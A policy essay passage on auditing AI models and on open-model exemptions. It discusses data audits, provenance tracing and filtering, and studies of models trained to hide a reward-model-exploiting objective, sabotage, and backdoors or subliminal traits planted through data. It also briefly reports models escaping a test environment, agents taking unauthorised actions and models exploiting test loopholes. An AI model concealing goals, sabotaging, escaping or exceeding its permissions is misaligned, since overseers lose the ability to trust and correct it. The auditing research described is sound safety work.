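Moonshot's account of its filtering is hard to check because outsiders have only the trained model. Many of an auditor's questions are about which texts the developer used, what it removed, and the order in which it trained the model on the rest. Researchers have answered such questions for models whose developers published their training data and code. Most of those models are far smaller than Kimi, and even complete publication leaves some questions unanswered.

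### What is in the data?

The best-known audit of a training set was of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, released the list in 2022. It contained no image files, so anyone training on it had to download the pictures first. The makers of Stable Diffusion trained early versions of their image generator on parts of it.

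In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's list included links to child sexual abuse images. Thiel couldn't lawfully open the suspect images, so he identified them using LAION's published scores, which estimated how likely each image was to be unsafe. He then sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to handle such material, helped verify the results. Thiel counted 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

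LAION took the dataset offline that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and researchers. The removal did not affect copies already downloaded or models already trained on the original dataset.

Fewer than one in five million entries were confirmed, so a random sample of a million would most likely have contained none of them. Thiel found them because other organisations already held fingerprints of known images. Images that nobody had catalogued were much harder to confirm, and dead links were impossible to check, so the true number was probably higher.

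LAION's itemised list of image addresses was enough for finding the abuse images while the links worked, even though the list didn't include the images themselves. A general description of the data would not have been enough, even an accurate one saying that LAION took image links from Common Crawl and used software to keep those whose captions matched the images. The OSI requires developers to list the public data they use, but a list that names every item is much more useful to an auditor than one that only names an archive.

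### Where did an output come from?

An auditor can also start from something the model wrote and work back to documents it may have learned from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares an answer from one of Ai2's OLMo models with that model's entire training data. The training data for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

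The tool looks for the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data. Comparing every stretch with every document would take far too long, so Ai2 built an index in advance that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. For each starting point in the answer, the tool looks up where the text from that point on would fall in the list. One of the two neighbouring entries always begins with the longest match, so a single lookup finds it. The tool can run the lookups for all starting points at once.

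It then keeps only the stretches least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their words are. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers of about 458 tokens, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds on a server without graphics chips.

When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found web pages with the same phrase, which a user could open to judge their reliability. It also found a line from OLMo's Tolkien-style story in Hobbit fan fiction. When OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics contest, the tool found one line of its working in the fine-tuning data. That line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, a step in many exercises, so the match isn't evidence that the contest problem had leaked. To check for a leak,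 an auditor would have to search for the problem itself.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. The model may have learned the phrase from other pages, or put it together from common words. Statistical methods can estimate which training examples influenced an answer, but they need too much computing power to work on trillions of tokens.

Exact matching also fails when the model rewords its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with some of the names changed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below another tool, HST, on a measure of how high each tool ranked the true source. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. Programmers often rename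 things, so an auditor who finds no match for a piece of code can't conclude that the model didn't copy it.

### How does a model learn and forget?

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the OLMo experiment that the Open Source Initiative cites. To watch a model learn facts it couldn't have seen before, the researchers used GPT-4 to write passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon.

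The researchers took OLMo checkpoints from three points in training, after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and resumed training on the original data with invented passages added. One version of the experiment inserted each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. Another used a paraphrase each time, and a third included each passage only once. A set of 1,800 fill-in-the-blank tests measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending. Some tests used the exact sentence, some a paraphrase, and some a conclusion that required combining several sentences.

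Each time the model saw a passage, the right ending quickly became more probable, and then less probable again as training moved on to other text. Let R(t) be the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak. The forgetting roughly followed

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁),

where a larger value of a means faster forgetting. Under this rule, the model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. For the 7-billion-parameter model's middle checkpoint, a was 0.25 when the passages were exact repeats and 0.21 when they were paraphrases, measured on the exact sentences. Later checkpoints were no better at picking up new facts than early ones, although the 7-billion-parameter model was better at it than the 1-billion-parameter one.

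Chang and colleagues suggest that if a fact appears too rarely, the model forgets it completely between appearances and never learns it, however long training lasts. A dangerous recipe that appears once among trillions of tokens may therefore leave no trace in the finished model, though the model may well learn one that hundreds of websites have copied. An auditor who finds alarming text in a dataset has a reason to test the model for that knowledge, but can't conclude from the text alone that the model has it.

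The experiment needed the checkpoints, the saved optimizer states and the order of OLMo's training data. Someone with only the final weights could fine-tune the model on invented facts and watch it forget them. But the training settings and the surrounding text would differ from those of the original run, so the results might not describe how the model first learned.

### Does filtering data remove a dangerous ability?

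A developer may filter its training data, hoping the finished model will lack some ability. To show that the filter made the difference, someone has to train the same model with and without it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The aim was to remove biology knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. As a safer substitute for testing that knowledge directly, the paper measured knowledge of related topics with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

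The team used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on these topics. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. For the main phase of training, the team deleted the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the total. For the short final phase, they trained one version with the same rule and another in which a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

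The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, while defences that developers add after training typically fail within several hundred.

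On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

The filtered models could still use an answer supplied in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web may get round the filter. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. Filtering also doesn't seem to work as well against tendencies such as writing abusive text. The team suspects that it works best for precise facts that appear in only a small share of the training documents.

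Even 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, since the attacks took only about 17 hours on two chips. Good training data is probably harder to get, because WMDP puts the cost of its datasets and tests at more than $200,000.

Outsiders can repeat this comparison, unlike Moonshot's, because they can download both kinds of model and the filtering code. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, what method it used, or how it checked the result.

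Publishing everything isn't always sensible, because a file of all the text removed for being dangerous would be very useful to both auditors and attackers. As a precaution, the team didn't release its dataset of the material it filtered out.

### Anthropic's auditing game

An auditor may also want to know whether a model has a goal that its developer didn't intend or hasn't disclosed. In March 2025 Anthropic published the results of a game that tested whether auditors could find such a goal. It trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, even where those scores were wrong. The training material included invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to conceal this objective and asked four teams to find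 out what was wrong with it.

Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into patterns that people can try to label. The fourth team had only API access, without the weights or the data, and did not find the objective.

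The game suggests that more access helps, but it can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, because every team had either both or neither. A better design would add one team with the weights but no data, and another with the data but only API access to the model. It would also need many more teams, since auditors differ in skill. Searching the data may have been unusually productive because some of the documents explicitly described the biases. When a model develops an unwanted behavior by accident, its training data probably won't describe that behavior so directly.

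Because people can't play the game again once they know the answer, Anthropic later built an AI agent to play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42% when the system pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal workings, and a search of the training data were both key to the agent's success. This is better evidence that the data has value of its own. However, Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, and says the agent sometimes struggles in ways a person wouldn't.

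*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes a similar model, trained from Llama 3.3 and released with its training data. Simple black-box methods failed to expose the model's objective. One pattern in the activations appeared when the model exploited the biases, but the researchers didn't run an auditing game, so they couldn't say whether the pattern would have led an auditor to the objective.

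A larger test provides weaker evidence that access to the weights helps an audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. That tool needs no access to the model's internals. White-box tools, which do need it, improved the investigator's results on some models and worsened them on others, partly by producing misleading evidence.

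This result comes from one AI investigator with particular tools, and a skilled person might learn more from the weights. It also doesn't measure the value of training data, because none of the tools searched it. *AuditBench* comes with its training data, so other researchers could add a search tool and measure how much it helps.

Audits are easier when a model doesn't try to hide its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an AI agent identified all three and didn't wrongly flag either of two harmless models.

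### Why publication doesn't prove where a model came from

An auditor who searches a published dataset assumes that the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. The auditor can't confirm this by running the published code on the published data and comparing the weights. Retraining is expensive, and even two runs with the same code and data normally produce slightly different weights.

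Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A graphics chip splits a long sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on its design. Training involves an enormous number of these sums, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Different machines may also draw different random numbers or feed in the data in a different order.

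An auditor who repeats the training therefore has to accept some difference between the two sets of weights, and a developer could hide a small fraud within that difference. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-1B* that a few training examples are enough to plant a backdoor. A dishonest developer could train on a clean dataset plus a few poisoned documents, then publish only the clean part, and no search of the published data would reveal the poison. Older methods of verifying a training run give only probable answers and could miss such a small addition.

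### Replaying a training run

The company Gensyn released Open-1B in September 2026 to try to solve this problem. The base model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn published the weights, the full dataset, the training code and a checkpoint for every 100 training steps. It also published a digital fingerprint of the model's state after each of the 80,957 steps.

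Gensyn wrote a software library called RepOps that performs each calculation in a fixed order, with the same rounding, on every supported type of chip. A single starting number, or seed, determines all the random choices, and the order of the data no longer depends on how many machines take part. An auditor can then load a checkpoint on one computer, fetch the same text, and do the work of the 48 original chips one after another. If the result's fingerprint matches the published one, the step happened as Gensyn says, because changing even one document would almost certainly change the fingerprint.

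Engineering problems interrupted the run, which Gensyn completed in seven segments. After each restart, it could compare the fingerprints of the repeated steps with those from before the interruption.

Replaying the whole run on one ordinary computer would take far too long, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many people each check a few steps. Together they would have to check nearly every step to rule out a small fraud. If someone had tampered with ten of the 80,957 steps, a thousand random checks would have only about a 12% chance of hitting at least one of them.

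The training took 29.5 days on 48 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 34,000 chip-hours. That would cost roughly $68,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3. Gensyn's software was about five times slower than PyTorch, the standard training software, not counting the time needed to compute fingerprints. If the same slowdown applied to the larger Olmo 3, its training bill would rise from $2.75 million to around $14 million. Few companies would voluntarily accept a fivefold increase for a model that already costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

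The slowdown also lowered the model's quality, because Gensyn could train it on only a tenth as many tokens as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a shared set of tests, compared with 31.9 for Ai2's model. Faster software would reduce the slowdown, and Gensyn expects to eliminate most of the delay from fingerprinting by moving that work onto the graphics chips.

The audit has two other limits. Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary, so people checking Gensyn's claims rely partly on its own software. The audit also covers only how the base model was made. Anyone who turned Open-1B into a chatbot would have to make the fine-tuning checkable too, because someone could also plant a backdoor at that stage.

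### What a complete release can still hide

A verified training run shows which data went into a model, but auditors still have to find out what the data contains. Reading all of OLMo 2's training data at 300 tokens a minute, without a break, would take one person about 29,000 years, so auditors depend on searches, classifiers and samples. These methods work well for things people already know to look for, such as catalogued images or published test questions, but much less well for problems nobody has thought of.

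Some problems may not be visible in the text. In 2025 researchers reported "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data seemingly unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the basic experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, so an auditor who read the remaining examples would have seen only numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of those examples. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's.

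However, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, a popular method that uses relatively little compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. The effect was strongest when the extra set was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the prompt. In one experiment with Alibaba's Qwen model, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the system prompt they had used in training, the figure was only 12.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. The original researchers had also found it in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains those results too.

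Subliminal learning seems an unreliable way to corrupt a model, but it's too early to dismiss it, given how many developers use LoRA. Training code may help an auditor more than the data in this case. The lists of numbers look harmless, but the program that generated them contains the instruction to love wolves. A developer who publishes the data without that program, or without saying which model wrote the numbers, leaves out the most useful evidence.

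An auditor who has only a description of the data can't confirm, for example, that the developer removed private records. Cryptography may eventually help when a developer can't publish the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which the developer publishes a fingerprint of its dataset and a mathematical proof that a fine-tuning run used that dataset. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing the data, though they still wouldn't know what it contained. A trusted inspector could examine the data in private and confirm that its fingerprint matched the published one, which would show that the inspected data was used in the fine-tuning run.

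### Audit questions by type of release

The middle column below describes Open Source AI as the OSI defines it. The last column assumes the developer has also published the data, but not necessarily any checkpoints.

| Audit question | Weights only | Weights, code and data information | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the data contain illegal or private material? | Only if the model happens to reproduce it | Outsiders can search the public part and must trust the description of the rest | Searches can find known items, but may miss unknown ones |
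| Which documents resemble this output? | Can't tell | Matches only in data that outsiders can still obtain | Exact matches are quick to find, but don't prove a cause |
| Did test questions leak into training? | A gap between public and private test scores is a hint | The code may show how the developer checked for leaks | Auditors can search for the questions, though rewording may hide them |
| How did the model learn or forget a fact? | Only the end result is visible | A new run on similar data gives a rough idea | Auditors can resume the original training if they also have checkpoints, optimizer states and the data order |
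| Did filtering remove a dangerous ability? | Tests can show that the ability is weak and hard to restore, but not why | The code shows how the filter works, but not what it removed | Auditors can compare models with and without the filter if they also have the removed data and can afford the training |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Prompts and internal patterns may reveal one | The training methods may also give clues | Searching the data may help too, but finding nothing doesn't rule one out |
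| Did these weights come from this data and code? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Usually impossible to prove, unless the developer made each step exactly repeatable and published checkpoints and fingerprints |

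## Why laws exempt open models and what openness each reason requires

The EU's AI Act excuses some open models from part of its paperwork, and the US government leaves open-weight models out of its voluntary pre-release testing. People who defend such exemptions give four main reasons: open models are already transparent, open release benefits the public, open developers are often small or unpaid, and some duties make no sense for a model that anyone can copy. These reasons depend on different kinds of openness, so a law that uses one definition of "open" for all of them will exempt some developers for reasons that don't apply to them.

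### What the developer has already disclosed

Disclosure duties exist so that regulators, customers and copyright holders can find out what a model is and how its developer made it. One argument for exempting open developers is that they have already published this information, so requiring them to file it too would take time and reveal nothing new.

The transparency reason rests on a doubtful premise, that the developer has already made the information public. People who download the weights can work out the model's size and architecture, so a duty to report those adds almost nothing, but they can't work out whose books the developer trained on or what it filtered out. For those questions, the premise holds only if the developer has published the data, or at least an itemised account of it, along with the code that prepared it. The transparency reason therefore fits Olmo 3 well, Open Source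 AI in the OSI's sense fairly well, and Kimi K3 hardly at all. A permissive licence doesn't help here because it contains no information about how the company made the model.

Even a fully open developer may leave important questions unanswered. Trillions of tokens of published data may show whether a model learned from patient records, but a small company that wants to build on the model would much rather read a two-page summary. A missing summary seems to matter less when the data is public, because anyone can write one and anyone can catch a false one. But the data and code don't include the results of the developer's own tests for dangerous abilities. The transparency reason therefore supports lifting a duty only where the developer has already published the information it requires.

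### Research, competition and a choice of suppliers

Open models benefit the public in ways that nobody pays the developer for. Researchers study them, start-ups build products on them, and customers can leave a supplier they dislike. Legal duties make release more expensive, so some developers would keep their models closed. If the lost benefits are worth more than what the duties protect, lawmakers should exempt open models from them.

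The independent researcher Burak Oktenli stresses in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that open-weight models make their users less dependent on providers. Operators of critical infrastructure can run one locally instead of sending sensitive data to a provider, and government agencies can adapt one without relying on a single vendor's policies or finances. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a case in which customers lost access to a provider's models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.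 A company running an open-weight model on its own machines could have carried on, though probably with a less capable model.

Competition and independence require weights that people can run and a licence that allows commercial use. Training data matters much less, because a firm can adapt Mistral Large 3 for insurance companies without knowing what the model was trained on. A restrictive licence can defeat these aims even when the weights are easy to find, as Llama 4's does for European companies and Kimi K3's does for the large hosts that could compete with Moonshot. K3 is also so large that most small firms would have to rent it from a host, which would leave them dependent on a supplier again. Some research requires only weights, which were enough for Arditi and colleagues to find the pattern behind refusals, but the OLMo experiment on learning and forgetting also required the data and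 checkpoints.

The size of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but they found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models. The software estimate is unreliable for predicting those effects because most open-weight models lack the materials that let programmers rebuild and improve open-source software.

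A more serious objection is that the exemption may achieve nothing. Large companies presumably publish weights because it suits their business, and many would still do so if they also had to describe their training data. Oktenli replies that large companies can afford months of legal costs while smaller American developers and research groups can't, so duties would mostly discourage the smaller ones. That is plausible, but it's a reason to exempt small developers whether or not their models are open.

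### Small and unpaid developers

The same paperwork is a heavier burden for five volunteers than for a company with a legal department. Many open developers are volunteers, students or academics who have no customers to pass the cost on to. Lawmakers should therefore exempt open developers from the paperwork.

Developers of open models are not necessarily small, whatever kind of openness they offer. Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon all publish weights, and a start-up with six employees has just as much trouble with paperwork whether its models are open or closed. Open models also vary widely in size. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

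A permissive licence comes closest to supporting the claim that open developers are unpaid, because a developer that lets everyone use its model for free gives up an obvious source of income. Releasing the weights is not enough to support that claim, as Moonshot's hosting clause shows.

Lawmakers could protect small developers with a threshold for staff, revenue or training cost, regardless of openness, but a defender of the exemption can argue that thresholds work badly for informal projects. A doctoral student who uploads a fine-tuned model has no annual accounts, and a dozen volunteers in six countries may not form a legal entity. An exemption for free releases covers these people without anyone having to count employees. This is a decent reason to exempt hobbyists and academics, but not a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

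### Duties that assume continuing control

Some duties, such as watching for misuse, fixing faults and withdrawing a dangerous version, only make sense for a developer that runs the model itself. A developer can't do these things for copies on other people's machines, so the law shouldn't require them. This argument depends only on people being able to download the weights, not on the licence or the training data. Meta couldn't do these things even for leaked copies of its first LLaMA model.

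Oktenli extends the argument to government testing before release. Users will fine-tune a published model, compress it and connect it to other software, producing thousands of variants. A federal test of the original could be out of date within days, he writes, but still reassure users that the government had approved the model. He would rather test the systems people run, including their tools, permissions and network access. He would also encourage open developers to publish digital fingerprints of their models and tests that others can repeat.

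Testers can still account for later variants by fine-tuning the model themselves before release and measuring how capable it becomes, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with their password-locked models. Testing deployed systems is also more likely to cover a power company's use of a model than that of someone who runs a private copy to write malware.

The developer also chose to give up control, and a manufacturer that knows it can never recall a product has more reason than usual to test it before sale. Defenders of the exemptions can fairly reply that this doesn't make later duties any more useful, since ordering Ai2 to monitor every copy of Olmo would protect nobody. Losing control is therefore a good reason to lift duties that apply after release, but not those that apply before it.

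### Release cannot be undone

Opponents of exempting powerful open models start from the same loss of control. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, close abusive accounts, quickly add a filter or, as Anthropic did in June, turn the model off. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to the copies, and people with a copy can remove its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. The developer therefore has to catch any serious problem before release.

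A developer can't take back a model after publishing it. When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, that is a reason to wait for better evidence, since the developer can still publish it later.

Good evidence is getting harder to collect because models now exploit loopholes in tests more often, according to Bengio and colleagues. They also report that in 2025 several companies tested new models, couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. An open-weight developer has fewer options because users can remove the safeguards. It can filter the training data, which helped in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, or keep the weights private.

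How much a delay achieves depends on other developers. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous for open release. If a rival publishes comparable weights two months later, the cautious company has delayed the risk by only two months. Checks that apply to every developer would do more, but no single government can impose them worldwide.

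This risk comes from releasing the weights. Publishing a model's data as well helps auditors, but it doesn't make the model any easier to recall, so it doesn't reduce the risk.

### How much risk a release adds

Supporters of open release reply that lawmakers should look at the risk a model adds to the risk that already exists. Roughly,

added risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it doesn't.

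Even if the developer keeps the weights private, people can still use closed models, earlier open models, search engines and textbooks. A model that can write a convincing phishing email adds very little, because many existing tools can already do that.

OpenAI tried to estimate how much risk releasing gpt-oss would add before it did so in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might, and compared the fine-tuned model with others. It did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and was at most slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the method and published a summary of its review that October.

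In Barry's figures and the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, open-weight models were also worse at hacking than closed ones. Oktenli adds that recent incidents involved closed models. In one, OpenAI had reduced its unreleased models' refusals for an internal test, and the models escaped their test environment and reached Hugging Face's working systems. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models took unauthorised actions during security tests.

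These incidents provide little evidence about whether open models are safer. The public knows about them because developers and testers were watching and reported what they saw. When someone misuses a private copy of an open model, the developer has no logs to check. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025, but warned against taking that as evidence of safety.

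A new open model can add risk even if it is less capable than the best closed models, because the companies running those models may block an attacker's requests or close the account. The added risk is better measured against what an attacker could already get from closed models despite their safeguards, or from the best open model available, than against the best closed model's full capabilities. By this measure, K3 was a modest step beyond GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. K3.1 Pro may have been a much larger step, since it scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test, even without the hacking data.

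The baseline also rises over time. Once one open model can do something dangerous, the next model with the same ability adds almost no risk. Over several years, each release could add little enough risk to pass the test while the total increase became large. A regulator could instead fix the baseline at a particular date, but would then hold the latest developer responsible for what earlier ones had released.

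Added risk still seems the right thing to measure, since banning weights that add no danger would have drawbacks and no benefit. There is reasonable evidence from 2025 and 2026 that gpt-oss and K3 added little risk. The evidence is weaker for the most capable open weights of late 2026, and lawmakers can't assume that the next release will be similar to earlier ones.

### Scrutiny without publication

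A developer can also let a few outsiders examine a model without publishing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't share everything relevant to safety with the public, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It has therefore given a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

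These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes independent review of it more valuable.

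The chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in November. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report, and acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". According to the letter, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. This finding concerns how the company works, so nobody could have learned it from a model's weights, and nobody outside the arrangement can check it.

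OpenAI announced a narrower scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on the assessment, the assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to researchers. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

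Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will send six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. Under the publication terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

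Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI will see selected internal tests and a few models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce takes no payment for the work and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

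OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI says no standards exist yet for such assessments, it expects to deepen these relationships, and assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

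| | Open-weight release | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may look | Anyone who can run the model | Six METR staff | Chosen staff from four organisations |
| What they see | The final weights and whatever else the developer publishes | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected material, which can include unreleased models, checkpoints and training data |
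| What they may publish | Their findings, within the terms of the licence | Their findings, after any redactions Anthropic requires | Their findings, after redactions and with some subjects excluded |
| Who can repeat the work | Anyone else with the weights and the same tests | Nobody without similar access | Nobody without similar access, except for tests on public models |

Embedded assessors can answer questions that researchers with only the weights can't, such as what the developer removed from the training data or how a model behaved before its final training. But the public has to trust the assessors' judgement and the company's redactions. With published weights, people who disagree with an evaluator can run the test again. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, now Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that reproducing a test may require access to the weights.

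A developer can combine the two. It could give assessors access before publishing the weights, while their findings could still change its decision, and other researchers could repeat the tests on the published model.

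## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for open-source AI. One is for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The other is for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and that developers can build into many systems. Llama, Kimi and Olmo are general-purpose models, so their developers would need the second exemption.

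Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the whole Act, unless they are high-risk, use a prohibited practice, or are subject to the disclosure rules in Article 50. An open-source program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its developer must meet the same requirements as a commercial rival. The makers of an open-source chatbot must still make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The exemption is therefore narrow, covering systems such as spam filters, for which the Act requires very little anyway. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act cites an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

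The exemption for general-purpose models is in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the model must come under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. A model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, can't qualify.

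Lawmakers explained the exemption in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. In recital 102 they argued that open models benefit research and the economy and that open releases are transparent, two of the usual arguments for exempting such models. They treated a model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Under recital 103, developers who make money from the model do not get the exemption. In recital 104 lawmakers conceded that an open release may reveal little about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so they kept the duties on those two subjects.

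### Three duties lifted, two kept

The Act puts duties on the "provider", roughly the person or company that develops a model and first supplies it in the EU under its own name. Supplying it for free still counts if it is part of a commercial activity. When a developer uploads a model to Hugging Face, the provider is the developer, not Hugging Face. The table is based on the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

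| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
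| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

Companies that build on an exempt model probably lose little from the exemption. To qualify for it, the developer must already publish the model's capabilities, its limitations and instructions for integrating it, which cover much of what the second duty would give those companies.

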